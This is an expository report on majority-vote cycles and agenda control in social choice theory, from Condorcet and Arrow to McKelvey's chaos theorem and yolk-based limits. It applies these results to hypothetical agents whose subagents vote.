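# Majority-vote cycles among subagents and exploitation through control of the agenda

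## How consistent members can form an inconsistent group

A majority cycle is a closed chain of options in which each one loses a majority vote to the next. Cycles can arise even when every member has a consistent ranking of the options. Whichever of these options the group has, a majority will vote to swap it for another, so the outcome depends on which options someone puts to the vote and in what order. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, is mostly about legislatures and committees, but it applies to anything that decides by majority vote, which could include a single agent whose parts want different things.

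Such an agent is a composite agent, a system that acts as one but chooses by combining the preferences of several parts, called subagents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an agent whose preferences divide into desires to eat, to sleep and to play. They apply the same vocabulary to neural networks, including large language models. In their model, each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the whole agent's distribution is a weighted product of these, so the subagents don't vote. *Why Not Subagents?* starts instead from an earlier argument that any system that can't be exploited but has gaps in its preferences can be viewed as a market or committee of subagents. A committee needs a rule for deciding, and majority vote is an obvious candidate. The theorems below don't establish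 whether any real agent has parts that vote.

A member's *preference* compares two options, x and y. The member prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. Preferences are *complete* if they cover every pair of options, and *transitive* if a member who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. A member whose preferences are complete and transitive can rank all the options from best to worst. An *aggregation rule* turns the members' preferences into a group choice. The group has a *majority preference* for x over y, or x *beats* y, when more members prefer x to y than prefer y to x. The *default* is the option that stands unless a vote replaces it. The *agenda* is the set of options put to a vote and the order of the votes. The *agenda setter*, who may be a member or an outsider, decides the agenda.

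### The three-option cycle

Suppose the agent with three desires has a free hour and can eat (a), sleep (b) or play (c). Its hungry part, member 1, ranks a over b over c. Its tired part, member 2, ranks b over c over a. Its playful part, member 3, ranks c over a over b. Each of these rankings is consistent.

The three members now vote on each pair. Members 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so a beats b by two votes to one. By the same margin, b beats c with the votes of members 1 and 2, and c beats a with the votes of members 2 and 3. The group therefore prefers eating to sleeping, sleeping to playing, and playing to eating. If its preferences were transitive, it would prefer eating to playing.

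The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, discovered such cycles in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), and they are often named after him. They are possible because the majority can consist of different people in each vote. Here, members 1 and 3 carry the first vote, 1 and 2 the second, and 2 and 3 the third. No member belongs to all three majorities, so no member holds the group's circular preference.

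The order of voting now determines the result. If the agent first compares a with b and then puts the winner against c, it chooses c. If it starts with b and c and then brings in a, it chooses a. If it starts with a and c and then brings in b, it chooses b. In each case the option that enters last wins, so an agenda setter can get any of the three outcomes by introducing that option last.

That trick depends on the cycle. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes, and where one exists, the order of the votes makes no difference. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that the Condorcet winner beats whatever it meets when it first comes up, and then beats everything that comes after. An agenda setter could keep it off the agenda, but could not defeat it by reordering the votes.

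### Why use majority rule at all?

The case for majority rule is very strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only voting rule that meets four modest conditions, which Miller formulates roughly as follows.

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member cast which vote.
- Neutrality: it makes no difference which option is which, so the rule cannot favour the default.
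- Almost resoluteness: if there is a tie, any single change of vote breaks it.
- Non-negative responsiveness: a vote that shifts towards an option never hurts that option.

By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping the names of the two options leaves the count unchanged, so by neutrality the result must be a tie. If one abstaining member then votes for x, the tie must break in favor of x, and further votes for x cannot change that result. The option with more votes therefore always wins, which is simple majority rule.

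Each familiar alternative to majority rule gives up one of the conditions. A rule that keeps the default unless two thirds vote for change is not neutral, and a rule that gives some members heavier votes is not anonymous. Giving up either condition may be acceptable, but somebody has to argue for it, whereas majority rule between two options needs little defence.

May's theorem covers only choices between two options. The natural way to extend majority rule to three or more is to apply it to each pair in turn, which is the procedure that produced the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the ways to avoid such cycles while keeping the attractions of majority voting are very limited.

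Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a finite number of members' rankings of the options, ties allowed, into a group preference. If there are more than two options, no such rule meets all five of the following conditions. The rule works for every possible combination of members' rankings (unrestricted domain). The group preference is always complete and transitive (social ordering). If every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group (weak Pareto). No member's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer (non-dictatorship). The group's preference between x and y depends only on the members' preferences between x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

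Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which the three-option cycle shows it fails. Every rule based only on rankings fails at least one of the conditions. The theorem does not cover rules that use other information, such as how strongly members care, and it does not imply that failures are frequent. It depends heavily on the first condition, which requires the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, and the rankings of actual members may be far less varied.

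### Options on a line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black analysed the best-known case in which members' rankings are restricted enough to rule out majority cycles. In this case, the options lie along a line, in an order that all the members recognise, and each member has *single-peaked* preferences. This means that the member likes one option best, the peak, and on each side of the peak prefers options closer to it. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) gives budget sizes and places along a road as examples of such options. Different members may have quite different peaks.

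The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot over warm over cold, Mama ranks cold over warm over hot, and Baby ranks warm over hot over cold. Mama and Baby vote for warm over hot, while Papa and Baby vote for warm over cold and hot over cold. The group therefore ranks warm first, hot second and cold third, without a cycle, even though Papa and Mama disagree about every pair.

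Black showed that for any odd number of members with single-peaked preferences, the median member's peak beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. This result is known as the median voter theorem. The median member is one whose peak has no more than half of the other members' peaks on either side. In a vote between that peak and any option to its right, the median member votes for the peak, as does anyone who shares it. Members whose peaks lie further left also vote for it, because both options are to the right of their own peaks and the median peak is nearer. Together these members form a majority. The same argument in reverse covers options to the left.

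This shows that there is a winner at the top, and a little more work shows that there are no cycles lower down either. Pick any three of the options. The members' preferences among those three are still single-peaked, so by the same argument one of the three beats the other two, and the three cannot form a cycle. Longer cycles are out as well, because when there are no ties every cycle of four or more options contains a cycle of three, as Miller notes. (With an even number of members there can be ties, and then the majority preference may fail to be a proper ranking, though strict cycles still cannot occur.)

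The eating, sleeping and playing agent falls outside the theorem because its members' preferences are not single-peaked. With three options on a line, preferences are single-peaked exactly when nobody ranks the middle option last. In the three-option cycle, member 1 ranks c last, member 2 ranks a last and member 3 ranks b last, so whichever option is in the middle, some member ranks it last. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) leaves this check as an exercise.

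So a composite agent whose parts disagree only about how much of one thing to have, such as how long to rest or how much to spend, is safe from cycles. But Conitzer observes that cycles can return once the options differ in two independent respects, and in spaces of many dimensions they can spread very widely.

### The four-option example

With three options in a cycle, the agenda setter can choose who will be disappointed, but each of a, b and c is some member's favourite, so somebody always gains. With a fourth option, the outcome can be worse for everyone. The following example, which the rest of the report also uses, comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). Miller uses the same rankings with one letter changed.

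Three members each rank four options, w, x, y and z, from best to worst. Member 1 ranks them z, w, x, y. Member 2 ranks them x, y, z, w. Member 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The votes on the six pairs of options are as follows.

| Pair | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y and z | 2, 3 | 1 | y beats z |
| x and y | 1, 2 | 3 | x beats y |
| w and x | 1, 3 | 2 | w beats x |
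| z and x | 1, 3 | 2 | z beats x |
| y and w | 2, 3 | 1 | y beats w |
| z and w | 1, 2, 3 | none | z beats w |

Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. Removing w leaves the same three-option cycle as before, with x, y and z in place of a, b and c. Every member ranks w immediately below z, so one can think of w as z with a small loss attached, which is the feature that a money pump needs. Economists call w *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another available option, here z, is better for every member.

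Let z be the default. Suppose the members vote *sincerely*, meaning that each votes for whichever of the two options they prefer, as if no further vote followed. In Ali and colleagues' version, the agenda setter is a fourth party who likes w best and z least. The setter first proposes y, which beats z with the votes of members 2 and 3. The setter then proposes x, which beats y with the votes of members 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with the votes of members 1 and 3. Voting then closes, and the group has moved from z to w, although all three members prefer z to w.

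No vote was rigged, and every member compared each pair of options correctly. Tracking the current option's position in each member's ranking reveals the mechanism.

| Option in force | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (default) | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| y | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| x | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| w | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

At each vote two members move up by one place and the remaining member drops by three. Majority rule counts the two against the one and takes no notice of how far anyone moves. The drop falls on a different member each time, so after three votes each member has been on the winning side twice, has gained two places and lost three, and stands one place lower than at the start. (Places in a ranking are not a measure of how much anyone cares, but here the direction of the overall change is the same for all three.)

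The result also depends on the setter's choice of order. Starting from z, the setter can propose the other three options once each in six different orders. Under sincere voting, three of these orders end at y, two end at x, and only the order y, x, w ends at w. None ends at z, because y beats z and z is never proposed again. Members would unanimously choose z over w in a direct vote, so a setter who wants w has to end the voting before anyone can call for one.

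## Why cycles can spread to every option

If the parts of a composite agent disagree about two things at once, such as how long to rest and how much to spend, each option is a point on a plane instead of a line. With an odd number of parts, there is then almost never a Condorcet winner, and without one the majority cycle includes every point on the plane. An agenda setter can then in principle lead sincere voters from any option to any other.

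### Options as points

These results belong to the *spatial model* of voting. Each option is a point in a space with one dimension for each way the options can differ. Each member has an *ideal point*, the option that member likes best. In the simplest version of the model, a member prefers whichever of two options is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance, and is indifferent if the distances are equal. Economists call such preferences *Euclidean*.

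The assumption is restrictive, but it lets us work out votes geometrically. For any two options, the *perpendicular bisector* is the line that cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. Every member whose ideal point lies on one side of this line prefers the option on that side, so counting the ideal points on each side gives the result of the vote.

On a line, two members who want to leave the current option want to move in either the same direction or opposite directions. In a plane, the directions they favor can partly agree, so an agenda setter can form many more majorities. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, draws an example with five members in which one option loses to proposals in four different directions, each supported by a different group of three. Majorities never favor exactly opposite directions, but they can favor many that are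 not quite opposite, and an agenda setter can exploit these differences by choosing which proposals to put to a vote.

### Median lines and mirror images

A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. If the number of members is odd, there is exactly one median line at each angle, and it passes through at least one ideal point. If three members' ideal points form a triangle, each side of the triangle is a median line, since two of the points are on it and only one is off it.

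Median lines determine how far a setter can move the group in one vote. Suppose the setter wants to move the group from the current option, p, in some direction, and the median line perpendicular to that direction lies ahead of p. Let p′ be the mirror image of p across that line. Then p loses to every point strictly between p and p′.

For any such point q, the perpendicular bisector of p and q is parallel to the median line. It crosses the path halfway between p and q, which is short of the median line because q is short of p′. The median line and everything beyond it are therefore on q's side of the bisector. Because the number of ideal points is odd, fewer than half lie on p's side of the median line. A majority lie on the line or beyond it, and those members all vote for q. At p′, the bisector is the median line itself, and the members on it are indifferent. Past p′, p wins, and it also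 beats any point in the opposite direction. Feld, Grofman and Miller derive most of their results in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989) from this fact.

The median voter theorem applies again. The point where the setter's path crosses the median line is the best point on the path for the median member, so it beats all the others. But the setter can go past the line by almost as much as p fell short of it and still win the vote.

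### Three votes around a triangle

Member 1's ideal point is (2, 3.46), member 2's is (0, 0) and member 3's is (4, 0). These are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 4. The default is the centre of the triangle, (2, 1.15), which is 2.31 from every ideal point. The setter calls a vote on a point just short of the current option's mirror image in one side of the triangle.

The setter reflects the centre in the bottom side and proposes a point at about (2, −1.15). Members 2 and 3, who sit at the ends of that side, find it very slightly closer than the centre and vote for it, while member 1's distance doubles. The setter next reflects this point in the left side, which joins members 1 and 2, and proposes about (−2, 1.15). Members 1 and 2 vote for it, and member 3 loses. Reflecting that point in the right side gives about (6, 5.77), which passes with the votes of members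 1 and 3 against member 2.

The table gives each member's distance from the option in force, using the exact mirror images. The actual proposals stop just short of those points, so each winner's new distance is very slightly smaller than the old one.

| Option in force | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.15), the default | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | |
| (2, −1.15) | 4.62 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2, 3 |
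| (−2, 1.15) | 4.62 | 2.31 | 6.11 | 1, 2 |
| (6, 5.77) | 4.62 | 8.33 | 6.11 | 1, 3 |

If the setter stops a hundredth of a unit short each time, nobody on the winning side gains more than about a hundredth of a unit in any vote. The losing member loses 2.31 units in the first vote, 3.80 in the second and 6.02 in the third. Each member loses once, by far more than they gain in the other two votes, so all three finish at least twice as far from their ideal points as they began and would vote to go back to the centre.

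That vote would close a cycle of four options. Call the centre z and the three later stops y, x and w, in the order the group reaches them. Each member then ranks the four points exactly as in the earlier four-option example, where the rankings may have looked contrived. Here they arise because each of the three members wants the group to be as close as possible to a particular point in a plane.

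In the plane, the setter can also move on from w. Reflecting (6, 5.77) in the bottom side again gives (6, −5.77), which is even farther out. Members 2 and 3 will support a proposal just short of that point.

### When an option is unbeaten

A group is safe from such moves only at an option that no proposal can beat. By the mirror-image argument, if a median line misses an option, the setter can beat that option by moving towards the line. So with an odd number of members, an option is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. The three sides of a triangle have no point in common, so the group in the example has no unbeaten option.

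In 1967 the economist Charles Plott described what this takes. One member's ideal point must be at the unbeaten option. The other members' ideal points must form pairs, with the two points in each pair on opposite sides of the option, on a straight line through it. Each pair then cancels out in any vote on leaving the option, and the member in the middle decides. (Miller notes that this pairing is not strictly necessary if several members share the middle position. The requirement is then that fewer than half of the ideal points lie on either side of any line through it.) When Plott's condition holds, the whole group ranks options as the middle member does, by their distance from the middle, so there are no cycles.

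This balance has to be exact. For three members with different ideal points, the three points must lie on a straight line. If they are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), the middle member's ideal point is a Condorcet winner. If the middle member's ideal point moves to (2, 0.1), the two outer members prefer (2, 0) to it, so it is not a Condorcet winner. But (2, 0) can also be beaten, because (1.995, 0.1) is closer to the ideal points of both the middle member and the member at (0, 0). The three median lines, which used to meet at the middle point, now form a long thin triangle.

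Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, makes the same point with five members. He starts from Plott's arrangement and moves one ideal point slightly, after which four of the five members will vote to leave the middle. The median voter theorem is much less sensitive to such moves, because when members shift along a line, a different member may become the median, but there is always a median.

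Having many voters does not remove the problem. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters. An unbeaten point can exist, but only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move from it that way as want to move the opposite way.

### McKelvey's theorem

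Even when every option loses to some other option, a setter may not be able to move the outcome far. In 1967 Gordon Tullock argued that majority cycles are generally confined to a small area and are therefore largely irrelevant. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, Tullock's article prompted the political scientist Richard McKelvey to take up the question.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if members have Euclidean preferences over a space of two or more dimensions and every option loses a majority vote to some other option, then a finite series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, including a Pareto-dominated one.

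The main step of the proof shows that a proposal farther out can always win. The argument is simplest in the plane with an odd number of members. If no option is unbeaten, the median lines do not all meet at one point. The smallest circle that touches all of them is called the *yolk*, and its size governs how many votes a setter needs. At least three median lines are tangent to the yolk and form a triangle around it, since otherwise a smaller circle would touch every median line.

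Take any option p. No point is on the outer side of all three lines, so at least one line has p and the centre of the circle on the same side. Reflect p in that line. The line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from p to its mirror image, and the centre is on p's side, so the mirror image is farther from the centre than p is. The points just short of the mirror image are also farther out than p, and they beat p, so the setter can move the group outward from any option.

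With enough votes, the setter can move the group any distance from the centre. If p is at a distance g from the line and the circle has radius r, reflecting p adds 4gr to the square of its distance from the centre. The setter can always choose a line for which g is at least r, because a point that moves away from the centre in any direction moves away from at least one of the three lines. Each vote can therefore add very nearly 4r² or more to the squared distance. In the triangle example, r is 1.15, and the squared distance goes from 0 to 5.33, then to 16, then to 37.33.

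The last step is to bring the group back to t, the option the setter wants. Once the group is far enough out, every member is closer to t than to the option in force, so the setter proposes t and wins unanimously. This means t can be anywhere, even somewhere no member likes, because it only has to be better than the option the group has reached.

The result does not depend on Euclidean preferences, though they make the geometry simple. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumed only that members' preferences vary continuously from option to option and that no two members agree exactly about all the options in any neighbourhood. Under these conditions, virtually all options generally belong to the same cycle. The cycle can stop short of the whole space only if the preferences at its boundary meet extremely restrictive conditions.

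The 1979 paper also covers rules other than simple majority. It applies to any rule under which one camp always has the power to decide, however the members divide into two camps. Weighted voting is such a rule if the weights can never produce a tie. Giving some subagents heavier votes therefore doesn't protect against this by itself, unless one subagent outweighs all the others combined and so dictates the choice.

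A group could deal with cycles by treating all the options in a cycle as equally good and choosing from the top cycle, whose members beat every option outside it. This works well when the top cycle is small, but the theorem seems to rule it out. As McKelvey points out, the rule is useless when the top cycle contains virtually every option, because it then excludes virtually nothing.

### Jumps and slides

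The triangle example depends on jumps from one option to another. In 1978 Norman Schofield studied what happens if the option in force must instead move continuously through the space, with a majority favouring the movement at every moment. Cohen and Matthews's *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets* treats this local, continuous cycling and McKelvey's global cycling as distinct approaches. Many later writers conflate the two, which Miller calls a mistake.

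In two dimensions, it matters whether the option moves continuously or in jumps. If it starts at the centre of the triangle and slides straight down, it gets steadily closer to members 2 and 3 until it reaches the bottom side at (2, 0). Moving further down takes it away from both of them, so they stop supporting the change. To reach (2, −1.15), the setter has to move the option across the side in one jump. A continuous path therefore stays essentially within the set of options that are not Pareto-dominated, which in this example is the triangle and its interior. This gives a composite agent that would consider only arbitrarily small changes some protection in two dimensions.

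A group voting by majority cannot count on having an unbeaten option when the options differ along several dimensions. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, gave thresholds for groups with smooth preferences. According to Schofield, an unbeaten option almost never exists once the space has at least two dimensions if the number of members is odd, or three if it is even. One dimension above the threshold, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and a series of votes can lead from any option to any other in the same region. With still more dimensions, there is only one region, so votes can lead from any option to any other in the whole space. McKelvey and Schofield (1986), in *Structural Instability of the Core*, extended this work to rules that require larger majorities.

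The proofs behind these thresholds were wrong. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, found the error and worked out which dimensions the approach implied. Saari then derived exact values by a different method. The correction concerns the number of dimensions needed to make unbeaten options disappear and doesn't affect the mirror-image argument for the plane. For simple majority rule, Saari's values agree with Schofield's thresholds of two and three, so the conclusion about unbeaten options still holds in that case.

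### Dimension, even numbers and edges

Saari asked when a group can have an unbeaten option that remains unbeaten after any sufficiently small change in members' preferences. If a proposal needs q of n votes to pass, an unbeaten option at a member's ideal point can be this robust only if the space has at most 2q − n dimensions. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of members, 2q − n is 1, so robust unbeaten options exist only when the options lie on a line. In higher dimensions, an unbeaten option requires Plott's exact balance, which small changes in preferences can upset.

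With an even number of members, a proposal needs one vote more than half. That raises 2q − n to 2, so a robust unbeaten option is possible in the plane as well. For example, if four members' ideal points form a four-sided figure with no inward corner, no proposal can beat the point where the diagonals cross, because any move away from it brings at most one member of each opposite pair closer. Moving a corner slightly shifts this unbeaten point but does not remove it. If one ideal point instead lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is unbeaten. With six or more members, the formula guarantees a robust unbeaten option for some arrangements, but others have none.

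An option can be unbeaten without being a Condorcet winner, because it may only tie with its rivals. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes a case with four voters and five options in which four of the options form a majority cycle, each losing to another by three votes to one. The fifth option ties two–two with all of them. No majority would vote to move to it or away from it, so a group that starts in the cycle can keep cycling among those four options indefinitely.

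The result is more favorable in the spatial model. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, consider an even number of members, at least four, with Euclidean preferences and no three ideal points on a line. They assume that exactly one option is unbeaten, and that it is away from the edge of the space and not at any member's ideal point. This option is not a Condorcet winner, but they prove that from every other option, some finite series of majority votes leads to it. An agenda setter could therefore lead such a group to the unbeaten option, and sincere voters would then stay there.

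Limits on the feasible options also matter, because a path that moves outward needs room. If only points with a second coordinate of −1 or less were feasible in the triangle example, (2, −1) would be unbeaten, even with three members and two dimensions. It is the closest feasible point to member 1's ideal, and every point closer to both member 2 and member 3 is infeasible. Small shifts in the ideal points would not change this much. A composite agent might be in a similar position if all its parts wanted more of everything than its resources allowed, since they would then be arguing about where to settle along that limit. McKelvey and Schofield allow for such cases by requiring one more dimension to rule out unbeaten options in a space with a boundary.

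### What "chaos" means

McKelvey's and Schofield's results are known as the *chaos theorems*. The name fits in the sense that, without an unbeaten option, majority preference places no limit on where a series of votes could end. But the theorems don't predict that a group will lurch from one option to the next, although the name suggests it. They prove that certain sequences of votes are possible, without determining which proposal comes next.

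At each stop on the setter's route, many other proposals would also have won. When the group in the triangle is at (−2, 1.15), for instance, members 1 and 3 would vote to return to the centre. The group goes on to (6, 5.77) only because the setter proposes that instead. If any member could make a proposal, or if proposals were chosen at random, the group could follow a quite different path with the same preferences.

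Fiorina and Shepsle warned in 1980 against confusing models with real committees. They argued that equilibrium and disequilibrium are properties of models, and that we have to observe a real committee to learn whether a model describes it. They noted that experimental committees with plenty of freedom to cycle did not seem to behave as the theorems might lead one to expect. They also imagined a committee whose decisions moved about with no visible pattern, until an observer noticed that each decision matched the ideal point of whoever was in the chair at the time. Knowing the members' preferences would not have been enough to predict those decisions without also knowing the chair's.

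## What an agenda setter needs, and how far the power reaches

McKelvey's theorem gives the agenda setter full control only under generous assumptions, most of which McKelvey himself recognised. Feld and colleagues list five.

- The setter knows every member's preferences.
- Members vote for the option they prefer, even if they barely prefer it.
- Members vote sincerely.
- The default can enter the voting first.
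- The agenda can include any number of proposals, and these can differ from one another as much as the setter likes.

The route around the triangle in the previous section relies on all five assumptions. If one fails, the setter can do less, but how much less varies widely.

### When the default enters

The setter has the most freedom when the group must vote between one proposal and the option in force before the setter reveals the next proposal. Members who don't know what is coming have little choice but to vote sincerely. The triangle and the four-option example both work this way.

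If the setter has to announce the whole agenda before the first vote, sincere voters still reach the same outcome. But members who know the agenda and each other's preferences can anticipate later votes, and a later section covers how far this protects them.

Voting on the default last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires, makes a bigger difference. The proposals compete with one another first, and the winner then faces the default, so the outcome is either the default or something that beats it directly. In the four-option example, the default is z, and only y beats z. A setter who wants w can get it through the earlier rounds, but it then loses to z unanimously. The setter does best by proposing a single option, their favourite among those that beat the default.

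This protection depends on the outcome being final. If the setter can open a new agenda tomorrow with today's outcome as the default, a series of one-vote agendas amounts to a single longer agenda taken one vote at a time.

### How far one vote can reach

Even if the default comes first and members vote sincerely, the setter may need an impractical number of votes. The size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, determines how many. The yolk has centre c and radius r. The radius is zero exactly when all the median lines meet at one point, in which case the group has a Condorcet winner. With three members, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideal points.

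Suppose the option in force, p, is at distance d from c. A winning proposal must lie between p and p′, the mirror image of p in some median line. Let c′ be the mirror image of c in the same line. The line passes within r of c, so c′ is at most 2r from c, and p is at most d + 2r from c′. Reflection preserves distances, so p′ is also at most d + 2r from c, as is every point between p and p′. One vote can therefore move the outcome at most 2r farther from c, and k votes can move it at most 2kr farther.

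In the triangle, r is about 1.15, so the limits after one, two and three votes are 2.31, 4.62 and 6.93. The setter's route reached 2.31, 4.00 and 6.11, meeting the limit on the first vote and falling short afterwards. A vote can add the full 2r only if there is a median line on the far side of the yolk from the current option, and the triangle does not always have one there. Feld and colleagues note that on an equilateral triangle a setter who starts at the centre needs at least three votes to get nearly 4r away, although the general limit would allow this in two.

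When such a line exists, the proposal lands on the opposite side of the centre. A setter who wants to move the group outward quickly therefore has to alternate between sides, making each jump longer than the last.

The limit matters most when the yolk is small. The three members from the previous section, at (0, 0), (2, 0.1) and (4, 0), just miss having a Condorcet winner. Their yolk has a radius r of about 0.05, so each vote can move the outcome at most 0.1 farther from the centre, and moving it two units out takes at least 20 votes. About 400 votes would always be enough, since each vote can add nearly 4r² to the squared distance. If the middle member moves to (2, 0), the yolk shrinks to a point and the setter cannot move the outcome outward at all. The two groups fall into different categories under McKelvey's theorem, but in practice the first is only slightly easier to manipulate than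 the second. Feld and colleagues' main conclusion is that agenda control grows continuously with r.

### Moving inward

Moving the group towards the centre is much easier. An option more than 2r closer to c than another beats it in a direct vote, because the reverse move would exceed the outward limit.

An option only slightly closer to c may lose to the option in force. Feld and colleagues prove that some third option then always beats the option in force and loses to the closer one, so two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre, whatever the size of the yolk. A setter who has led a group far from the centre has to close the voting promptly, because anyone else who can make one or two proposals can bring it back.

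### Limits on the size of a step

A group could also forbid proposals that are too far from the option in force. Suppose a proposal at distance s from p wins. The median line at right angles to the step must then be at least halfway along it. That line passes within r of c, so c must be some distance a ≥ s/2 − r ahead of p in the direction of the step. The step therefore changes the squared distance from c by s² − 2sa, which is at most 2rs.

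With r = 1 and a maximum step of 6, each vote can therefore add at most 12 to the squared distance. Feld and colleagues worked out how this limit affects outward movement.

| Distance of the option in force from c | Farthest distance after one more vote | Outward gain as a share of the 2r maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 29% |
| 30 | 30.20 | 10% |

Getting 30 units from the centre takes at least 15 votes without the rule and at least 75 with it. This is because a distant option loses only to proposals roughly sideways or inward from it, and a short sideways step barely increases the distance from the centre. Feld and colleagues suspected that in two dimensions such a rule would stop all outward movement beyond some distance, but did not try to prove it.

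The opposite rule, a minimum distance between proposals, does much less to limit the setter, who wants long jumps anyway. Feld and Grofman discuss this kind of restriction in *Stability induced by no quibbling*. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, shows that a minimum distance above 2r makes the centre of the yolk unbeatable, which also follows from the limit on one vote. But Tovey then constructs a cycle of three options far out around an equilateral triangle, and these options can be arbitrarily far apart. A group that starts away from the centre can therefore still cycle under this rule.

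### Members who ignore small gains

The setter's route also fails if members won't replace the current option for a tiny improvement. Tovey assumes that each member votes for a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal point by more than some threshold, ε. If ε is greater than r, no proposal can beat the centre of the yolk. If ε is greater than 2r, every winning proposal brings the group at least ε − 2r closer to the centre, so cycles are impossible and the group reaches an unbeatable option after a limited number of votes. With r = 1, ε = 2.5 and a start 10 units from the centre, this takes at most 18 votes, whatever anyone proposes.

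These thresholds are sufficient for any group with a yolk of that size, but a smaller one may be enough for a particular group. In the triangle, the best proposal for any two members together is the midpoint between them, 2 units from each. The centre is 2.31 units from each member, so a threshold of 0.31 makes it unbeatable, although r is 1.15. That threshold may not rule out cycles among options farther out. The drawback of a threshold is that the group also rejects real improvements that fall below it, including ones that every member wants.

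### Why small groups get less protection

All these limits depend on r, so they are reassuring only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the ideal points. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, prove that in two dimensions r is at most half the radius of any circle containing all the ideal points. With three members, only an equilateral triangle reaches that maximum, so the triangle example is the worst case. They also show that adding two members cannot enlarge the yolk if the line between their ideal points passes through it. New members who roughly balance each other therefore tend to make the group harder to manipulate.

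Suppose an odd number n of members have ideal points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The outermost median lines join pairs of points that are as nearly opposite as possible, and these lines pass closer to the centre as n grows. The yolk's radius is sin(90°/n).

| Members | Radius of the yolk | Farthest one vote can take the group from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
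| 7 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 101 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

With three members, one vote can take the group from the centre to just short of the circle. With nine, the same move takes at least three votes, and with 101 it takes at least 33.

Real ideal points are less regularly arranged, but the trend is similar. Koehler (1990), in *The size of the yolk*, computed yolks for committees of different sizes and found that the yolks were small and shrank as membership grew. Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, proved that if members are a random sample from a suitably centred population, the yolk shrinks towards a point as the sample grows. A population is centred in this sense if it has a point such that any line missing that point has less than half the population on its far side. Normal distributions qualify, as do uniform distributions over a square or a disc.

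The theorem is of little use for a composite agent with three to ten subagents, because Tovey states that the result does not hold for small, committee-sized groups. For 600 voters spread uniformly over a unit square, Tovey's bound on the rate of shrinkage puts the chance of a radius above 0.2 at less than 0.000064, but the bound is too loose to be useful for 100 voters.

Adding voters doesn't always shrink the yolk. If voters are equally likely to be at each corner of an equilateral triangle, the yolk stays about as large as it is for three voters, however many there are. Tovey mentions such a triangular pattern in the US Congress of the 1960s. By the same reasoning, a composite agent with thousands of parts in three equal camps would be about as exposed to agenda control as one with three parts.

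Having an even number of members helps a small group. Four members in a plane always have an unbeaten option, as the previous section's two arrangements show for cases where no three ideal points are in line. But Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, note that the probability of an unbeaten option in the plane falls rapidly towards zero as an even-numbered group grows.

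### How hard it is to find the agenda

Finding an agenda is easy when the list of options is finite and the setter knows the members' preferences. The setter works out the winner of every pairwise vote, draws an arrow from each option to those that beat it, and searches for the shortest path from the default to the target. This search either finds the shortest agenda or shows that none exists. With nine members and 1,000 options, working out the votes takes about 4.5 million comparisons.

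When the options are points in a plane, the setter can build an agenda by following the proof of McKelvey's theorem, using any three median lines that form a triangle. The agenda may not be the shortest possible, but constructing it requires only simple arithmetic.

The problem can become hard when there are many members and many dimensions. Bartholdi, Narasimhan and Tovey showed in 1991 that deciding whether the yolk's radius is zero is co-NP-complete if the number of dimensions is not fixed. This means that no known method avoids extremely rapid growth in running time on the worst cases. Martin and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry for single options. One median line that misses an option proves that it can be beaten, but there is probably no comparably short proof that an option is unbeaten. A setter facing a large group in many dimensions might therefore struggle to find a winning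 proposal even where one exists.

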